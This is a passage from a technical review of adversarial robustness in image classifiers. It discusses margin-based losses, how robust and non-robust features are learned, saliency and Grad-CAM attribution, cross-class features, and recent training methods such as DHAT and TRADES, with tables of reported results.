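These theorems describe margins that grow as a side effect of training with cross-entropy, or training on attacked inputs. They do not cover a deep network whose loss rewards the gap directly. Some consequences of rewarding the gap are easy to work out for a linear classifier, though, and they depend on the form of the loss.

A hinge loss with a weak enough penalty on the weights gives the maximum-margin classifier, so the shortcut theorem of Puli and colleagues applies to it too. Rewarding the margin without limit can be worse. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy minus γm, where m is the margin, and the shortcut is right for 90% of the training examples. Each of those examples pushes the shortcut's weight up by at least γ, and each other example pushes it down by at most 1 + γ. The net push is therefore upward whenever 0.9γ exceeds 0.1(1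 + γ), which happens when γ is above 0.125.

With γ = 0.5 and the simulation's settings, the shortcut's influence would grow so much faster than that of the stable feature and the noise that the classifier would get every misleading training example wrong. Cross-entropy alone eventually gets them right, if only by memorising them. Capping the reward removes this problem, and a loss that also pulls large margins back discourages unequal margins too. None of these changes would separate the strong feature from the weak ones in the first example, because all the inputs there have the same margin.

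Gradient descent can also be slow to reach the most robust boundary. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1. Gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, which is at 0. But the boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator approaches a constant while its denominator grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the error shrinks as slowly as it does for linear classifiers.

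Because convergence to a maximum-margin solution is slow, deep networks trained for a normal length of time may be far from one and may not share its benefits or weaknesses. A loss that explicitly rewards the margin acts from the first training step, so slow convergence is not a reason to expect small side effects from it. Such a loss also acts while the network is still learning its features, whereas the linear results assume fixed features.

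Even in two-layer networks trained on similar data, a preference for large margins can lead to either fragile or robust features, depending on the activation function. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a proof that gradient flow finds robust solutions on clustered data if the network uses a polynomial version of ReLU instead of the usual one.

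## Which features do these classifiers use when they are attacked?

The most direct test would be to train the same network once with cross-entropy and once with a gap-widening loss, attack both versions, and compare the features behind their mistakes. No published study appears to have done this. Elsayed et al. and Nar et al. compared the accuracy of such networks under attack, but not their features. *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2022) compared which pixels mattered under several losses, including a margin loss, but it studied networks that measure how similar two pictures are, and it did not attack them.

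The evidence on features is indirect. It comes from Lipschitz-constrained networks trained with a hinge loss, from ordinary adversarial training, and from a method that trains networks to imitate very confident predictions.

### Training on one kind of feature

Researchers can test whether a kind of feature is useful by building training data in which only that kind predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues did this for robust features, using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and changed it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same values in the network's second-to-last layer, then gave it the training picture's label. Features that the network does not use still came mostly from the unrelated picture, so they no longer predicted the label.

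A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy on clean and attacked test pictures. A new network trained on pictures built with an ordinary network was accurate on clean pictures but had almost no robustness.

They also built data in which only the non-robust features match the label. For example, they changed a picture of a cat slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a dog, then labelled it "dog". To a person, it looks like a mislabelled cat. In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat "dog". The table gives accuracy on normal test pictures with their correct labels.

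| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. A network that learned only robust features from that data would classify every cat as a dog and score close to 0%, so the 43.7% must come from non-robust features. The random labels are a slightly weaker test because the perturbations can carry a little robust information about the new label.

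Researchers could also use the fixed-rule data to compare losses. Both robust and non-robust features predict the training labels, but only the non-robust ones predict the correct labels of the test pictures. If a network trained with a gap-widening loss fitted the training data as well as one trained with another loss but scored lower on the test, the gap-widening loss probably made it rely more on robust features.

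Non-robust features may also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on fixed-rule data made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these data were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as we would expect if they tend to learn the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50.

Elsayed and colleagues attacked their large-margin ImageNet network with images designed to fool the cross-entropy network. Accuracy fell from about 78% to 59%, compared with 44% when they designed the attack for the large-margin network itself. The transferred attack therefore reduced accuracy more than half as much as the direct one, without using any information about the large-margin network, which suggests that the two networks share some fragile features. But the perturbation budget was about 25/255,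 which is large enough that even perturbations unrelated to any feature might have caused some of the errors.

### Mapping the difference between two logits

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of a picture affects a network's output, usually using the gradient. Many maps use the gradient of a single logit, but the prediction depends only on the differences between logits.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the picture to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without affecting the prediction. For example, brightening a pixel on the wall behind a cat might raise both the cat and dog logits by 0.05, while brightening a pixel on the cat's ear raises the cat logit by 0.03 and lowers the dog logit by 0.01. A gradient map of the cat logit would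 make the wall seem more important than the ear, whereas a map of the cat logit minus the dog logit would give the wall 0 and the ear 0.04.

The problem also affects Grad-CAM, a popular method that maps regions instead of single pixels. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer produces grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern at different positions. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by the average gradient of the chosen logit with respect to it, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows how to leave the network's probabilities unchanged while altering a Grad-CAM map that should locate a soccer ball.

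Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, replace the single logit with

Δ = z_c − β(the other logits)

where c is the class of interest and β is the mean of the other logits, their maximum, or a smooth function between the two. For the daylight photograph of a cat, with logits of 3, 2 and −1, Δ is 2.5 with the mean and 1 with the maximum. The maximum version maps the logit margin, which is the quantity an attacker has to reduce to zero. Its drawback is that the map can jump when another class becomes the runner-up. Piland and colleagues recommend the mean when there are many classes, because the highest of many logits varies more from picture to picture.

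They report that the mean version closely matches Grad-CAM on normal ImageNet networks. This is probably because the gradients of cross-entropy with respect to the logits sum to zero, so training hardly changes how the average logit depends on the features. They then fine-tuned the networks so that Grad-CAM highlighted the edges of the picture while the predictions stayed accurate. The mean version was more resistant to this manipulation.

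Mapping the gradient of the softmax probability would also avoid the problem of shared changes, but it would work badly for networks with wide gaps. With two classes, this gradient is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class. At wide gaps this factor is almost zero, so rounding could leave the map blank, just as it can make cross-entropy attacks fail. The gradient of the logit difference doesn't shrink in this way. Scaling up the logits makes it larger, but rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes this effect.

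Another method measures the input margin separately in different directions. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which predicted the label. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 in that direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. A short distance in a given direction therefore suggests that the network uses a feature in that direction.

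They also removed the fine detail (high frequencies) from the CIFAR-10 training pictures. A network trained on these filtered pictures was almost insensitive to changes in fine detail, yet its accuracy on normal test pictures was only about three points lower. A network trained on normal pictures scored 27.5% on the filtered ones, so it had relied on fine detail it didn't need. All these networks were trained with cross-entropy, but the same measurement would work for a gap-widening loss.

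### Saliency in hinge-trained Lipschitz networks

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, come closest to testing how a margin loss affects saliency maps. Their networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With two classes, the network has a single output f(x), positive for cats and negative for dogs, and the loss is

loss = average f on dogs − average f on cats + λ · average of max(0, m − y·f(x))

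where y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the last term is the hinge loss with target margin m. The first two terms reward the average margin without limit, which is safe here because the network can't scale up its output.

The first two terms are connected to optimal transport, the problem of turning one collection of points into another with the least total movement. The solution pairs cat pictures with dog pictures. The best possible f falls by exactly 1 per unit of distance from the cat picture to the dog picture in each pair. Since f can't change any faster, it falls fastest along the straight line between them. The gradient at a cat picture therefore gives the direction towards its paired dog picture.

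Serrurier and colleagues prove that this remains true with the hinge term. If the two classes are separate and m is small enough, |f(x)| also equals the exact distance to the boundary, so the certificate is as large as possible. An attacker who follows the gradient for that distance reaches the boundary by the shortest route. In such a network, a saliency map shows which pixels the best attack would change.

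These results hold for the ideal solution, but the trained networks behave similarly. Following the gradient turned a handwritten 0 into a 5, and changed hair colour and smiles in photographs of faces. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way produced less noisy maps than an ordinary one, with more of the highlighted pixels on the object. Serrurier and colleagues also report that the constrained network's maps were much closer to the regions that people had marked as important in a large set of ImageNet pictures.

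The hinge term may not be responsible for this. The networks used for comparison had both a different loss and no Lipschitz limit, and the theorem about the gradient's direction holds even without the hinge term. A fairer test would train the same Lipschitz network with cross-entropy.

Clearer gradients also appear in adversarially trained networks. Ilyas and colleagues explain why with a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. An ordinary classifier weights each feature by the difference between the class averages divided by the feature's variance σ². Training against ℓ2 attacks replaces σ² with

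σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ is a different constant from the one in the hinge loss, and falls as the attack budget grows.

Suppose one feature has a class difference of 1 and a variance of 1, while a second has a difference of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first, even though an attacker can reverse it much more easily. With λ = 10, robust training reduces that ratio to about 1.7. The gradient then looks more like the visible difference between the classes.

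But a clear map doesn't prove that a classifier uses sensible features. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the gradient of a logit can reflect what pictures of a class look like rather than what separates them from other classes. In their experiments, training CIFAR-100 networks to model the pictures in each class made the maps clearer but lowered accuracy in one case from 78.0% to 72.2%.

### Features that several classes share

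In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) study features that help to recognise more than one class, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they multiply every value in the network's second-to-last layer by its weight in that class's logit, which gives each feature's contribution to the logit. They average these contributions over attacked test pictures of the class, then compare two classes by the cosine similarity of their average contributions. A similarity of 1 means that the features contribute in the same proportions, and 0 means no overlap.

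Suppose that wheels, a curved roof and a cargo bed contribute 2, 2 and 0 to the car logit on pictures of cars, and 2, 0 and 2 to the truck logit on pictures of trucks. The similarity is 0.5. If the wheels' contribution falls to 0.4 in both classes, the similarity drops to 0.04.

Wei and colleagues add up the positive similarities over all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The table covers one network adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255.

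| Stage of training | Total similarity | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 passes through the data | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust version | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| End of training, after 200 passes | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The network first gained shared features and then lost most of them, while its robust accuracy on test pictures rose and then fell. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a change in what lowers the training loss. Early on, wheels help to distinguish a car from birds, frogs and most other classes, so using them lowers the loss. Once these distinctions are easy, wheels mainly raise the truck logit on pictures of cars. The network can then lower the loss further by relying on features found only in cars and by memorising individual pictures, but this works less well on new pictures.

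The same loss of shared features occurred on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under ℓ2 attacks and in a transformer. At a budget of 2/255, where robustness declines little late in training, shared features hardly changed between the best version and the last. In faster adversarial training with single-step attacks, robust accuracy suddenly fell to nearly zero and the total similarity fell to 2.1.

Soft labels seem to prevent much of the loss of shared features. If the label for a car also gives trucks a probability of 8%, for example, the network isn't penalised for doing the same. Wei and colleagues found no large difference in shared features between the best and last versions of a network that learned from another network's soft predictions. This fits with Seguin and colleagues' finding that student networks lost much of their robustness when shuffling the logits removed the information about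 which classes were similar.

This evidence is only correlational, since nobody forced a network to keep its shared features and checked whether it stayed robust. Like single-logit maps, the measure also counts contributions that are the same for every logit and so don't affect the prediction. If the wheels contributed an extra 6 to every logit, the predictions would be the same, but the similarity in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.94. This probably matters little within one cross-entropy run, because training barely changes the part that all the logits share. A comparison between losses should first subtract the average logit.

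Wei and colleagues also offer a theory, and although their experiments use cross-entropy, the theory uses a gap-widening loss. It minimises the negative logit margin on attacked inputs, plus a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). There are three classes. Each has one feature of its own, with weight w₁, and shares one feature with each of the other two, with weight w₂. When a feature is present, its value has mean μ and standard deviation σ. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, the best weights are

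w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ

w₂ = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ, or 0 if this is negative

Training gives the shared features less weight because they also raise the logits of rival classes, and the loss always uses the higher rival logit. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a budget of 0.1 gives weights of 0.80 for the unshared features and 0.52 for the shared ones. Once the budget passes 0.36, training drops the shared features completely.

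Wei and colleagues prove that increasing w₂ up to w₁ makes the correct class more likely to beat any one rival under attack, and conclude that dropping shared features is harmful. But the correct class has to beat both rivals for the prediction to be correct. At a budget of 0.1, raising w₂ from 0 to w₁ increases the chance of beating both from 94.5% to 97.8%. At a budget of 0.4, it lowers that chance from 66% to 57%, even though the chance of beating a given rival rises from 66% to 71%. In this model, putting a little weight on the shared features stops helping overall accuracy at exactly the budget where training drops them. The theory therefore does not explain why dropping shared features would reduce robustness, although it may still do so, as the experiments suggest.

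The theory suggests how soft labels preserve shared features. Its smoothed loss slightly rewards higher logits for the rival classes, and the shared features raise those logits. With 10% smoothing, w₂ reaches zero at a budget of 0.41 instead of 0.36. A loss that pushes the runner-up down harder might have the opposite effect, but this is untested.

### When high confidence comes from the background

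UIAT, an adversarial training method from 2023, slightly changes each training picture to make the network more confident in the correct class, the reverse of what an attack does. It then trains the network to give similar probabilities on this version and the attacked version of the picture. This resembles a gap-widening loss because it pulls predictions on attacked pictures towards ones with a large lead, although UIAT has no margin term.

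Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, found that some of this confidence comes from the background of the image rather than the object. They used Grad-CAM on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and measured how much the highlighted region overlapped with the foreground and the background. As the reverse attacks became stronger, the highlighted region shifted towards the background much more in the UIAT network than in one with plain adversarial training.

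They mostly define the foreground as the region that a class activation map highlights, rather than a human-drawn outline of the object. The measurement therefore shows that attention spread to regions that mattered little before, which may not always be the true background. Each map also uses only a single logit.

The proposed correction, DHAT, hides the foreground and runs the network on the background alone. It subtracts the resulting logits from those of the high-confidence picture and trains the network to match the difference. If the high-confidence logits for sheep, cow and dog are 8, 3 and 1, and the background alone gives 3, 1 and 0, the new target is 5, 2 and 1. This narrows the top-two gap from 5 to 3 by removing the part that comes from the background.

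DHAT also rewards the length of the component of the high-confidence logits perpendicular to the background logits. This is meant to make the two sets of logits less alike, but the network can also increase the reward by scaling up all its logits, as it can with an unbounded reward for the margin.

The table compares the two methods with a WideResNet. The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The robust gap is the difference in robust accuracy between training and test pictures.

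| Data and method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, UIAT | 82.9% | 52.2% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, DHAT | 84.0% | 53.1% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, UIAT | 57.7% | 29.0% | 11.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, DHAT | 59.1% | 30.2% | 4.2 points |
| ImageNet, UIAT | 62.6% | 40.2% | 14.7 points |
| ImageNet, DHAT | 65.9% | 41.7% | 9.5 points |

DHAT improved both accuracies on all three datasets, and its attention maps overlapped more with the foreground. In a separate test of its two parts, subtracting the background logits alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.4% to 49.5%, the perpendicular term alone raised it to 49.7%, and using both raised it to 50.3%.

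Zhang and colleagues treat a large robust gap as a sign that the network relies on misleading features, but memorising the training pictures would also widen the gap. Their more detailed CIFAR-10 comparison gives UIAT a gap of 9.4 points instead of 7.9. In that comparison, DHAT reduced the gap by 5.9 points, of which 4.8 came from lower robust accuracy on training pictures and only 1.0 from higher accuracy on test pictures.

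More confident training targets can make a network less robust on new pictures. In the same comparison, raising the budget of UIAT's reverse attacks from 4/255 to 12/255, which makes the targets more confident, increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 61.5% to 65.3% on training pictures but lowered it from 52.1% to 50.9% on test pictures. It is unknown whether directly rewarding the logit margin would also shift attention to the background.

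### Do attacks always exploit features?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that some attacks exploit an adversarial bug, their term for a weakness of one particular network, instead of changing features that predict the label. The studies above assume that an attack succeeds by changing such features.

To test whether an attack changes a real feature of the data or exploits a bug, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random starts. An attack that changes a real feature should also change these networks' predictions. They measured how far the four networks' average probabilities moved and divided this by the typical difference between clean pictures of the original and target classes. A score near 1 means the attack changed the predictions as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 suggests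 a bug.

Two checks support this measure. In the first, Crawford and colleagues designed attacks that fooled one network but not the other four, then trained new networks on the attacked pictures, with wrong labels assigned by the fixed rule. These networks reached 7.8% test accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing, while networks trained on ordinary attacks reached 33.4%. In the second, randomly flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring the pictures restored the correct prediction for 86% of the single-network attacks but only 4.5% of ordinary ones.

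The table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks, counting a score below 0.1 as a likely bug.

| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks that were likely bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

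At the usual attack budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network changed features that the other networks also used, but more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network did not. Feature-based explanations therefore work well for ordinary networks at this budget but don't account for many of the errors that robust networks still make. However, a weakness shared by all networks of one design would look like a feature of the data under this measure.

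A training method can also remove bugs without changing the features. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of likely bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the features stayed at about 3.3/255, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training. So a small gain in robust accuracy from a gap-widening loss would not prove that the network had learned more robust features.

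Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with robust training data. The new network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on this network at 8/255 were likely bugs, although the researchers had expected bugs to explain the difference. The network had again learned non-robust features, even from pictures designed to contain only robust ones. This weakens the claim that such data isolate robust features, but not the finding that non-robust features alone can predict the label.

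### What networks lose with their non-robust features

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested whether adversarial training discards non-robust features in a small network that compressed 100 input features into 20 values and then tried to reconstruct them. Elimadi made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2, so the non-robust features were known in advance. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings, while ordinary training dropped none in two of them.

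The set-up makes this result almost inevitable. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length. In one setting that was roughly 1, several times the largest possible value of a weak feature. Failing to reconstruct a weak feature also added only about 1/900 as much squared error as failing to reconstruct a strong one. The network also wasn't a classifier, so the experiment illustrates the idea but provides little evidence about classifiers of photographs.

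Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about real pictures in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They made training sets from five kinds of medical image, using small perturbations and random wrong labels as Ilyas and colleagues had done. Networks trained on these sets did much better than chance on unperturbed test images. Accuracy averaged equally over the classes was 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays used to detect pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

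They also compared ordinary networks with networks trained with TRADES, which discourages them from using non-robust features. The corrupted images had changes such as noise, blur and altered contrast.

| Images | Ordinary: clean, corrupted | TRADES: clean, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6%, 24.9% | 76.1%, 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9%, 27.7% | 72.6%, 60.9% |

Training with TRADES, which discourages non-robust features, lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets. It raised accuracy on corrupted images in every dataset except the chest X-rays. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the ordinary networks had almost no accuracy left, while the TRADES networks kept 57% to 74%. TRADES may also help with corruption for reasons unrelated to features, and training the ordinary networks on noisy or blurred images might have narrowed the difference.

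A classifier may be able to keep some of the useful non-robust features. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, attack only the less important pixels during training, so that fragile patterns on the object still predict the label. A person can mark the important pixels, or a program can choose the smallest set that accounts for half of the total gradient in an adversarially trained network. Redgrave and Czajka report that clean accuracy rose and that robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same or improved. The gains were largest at small attack budgets, where an attacker has less room to reverse the fragile patterns that this training preserves.
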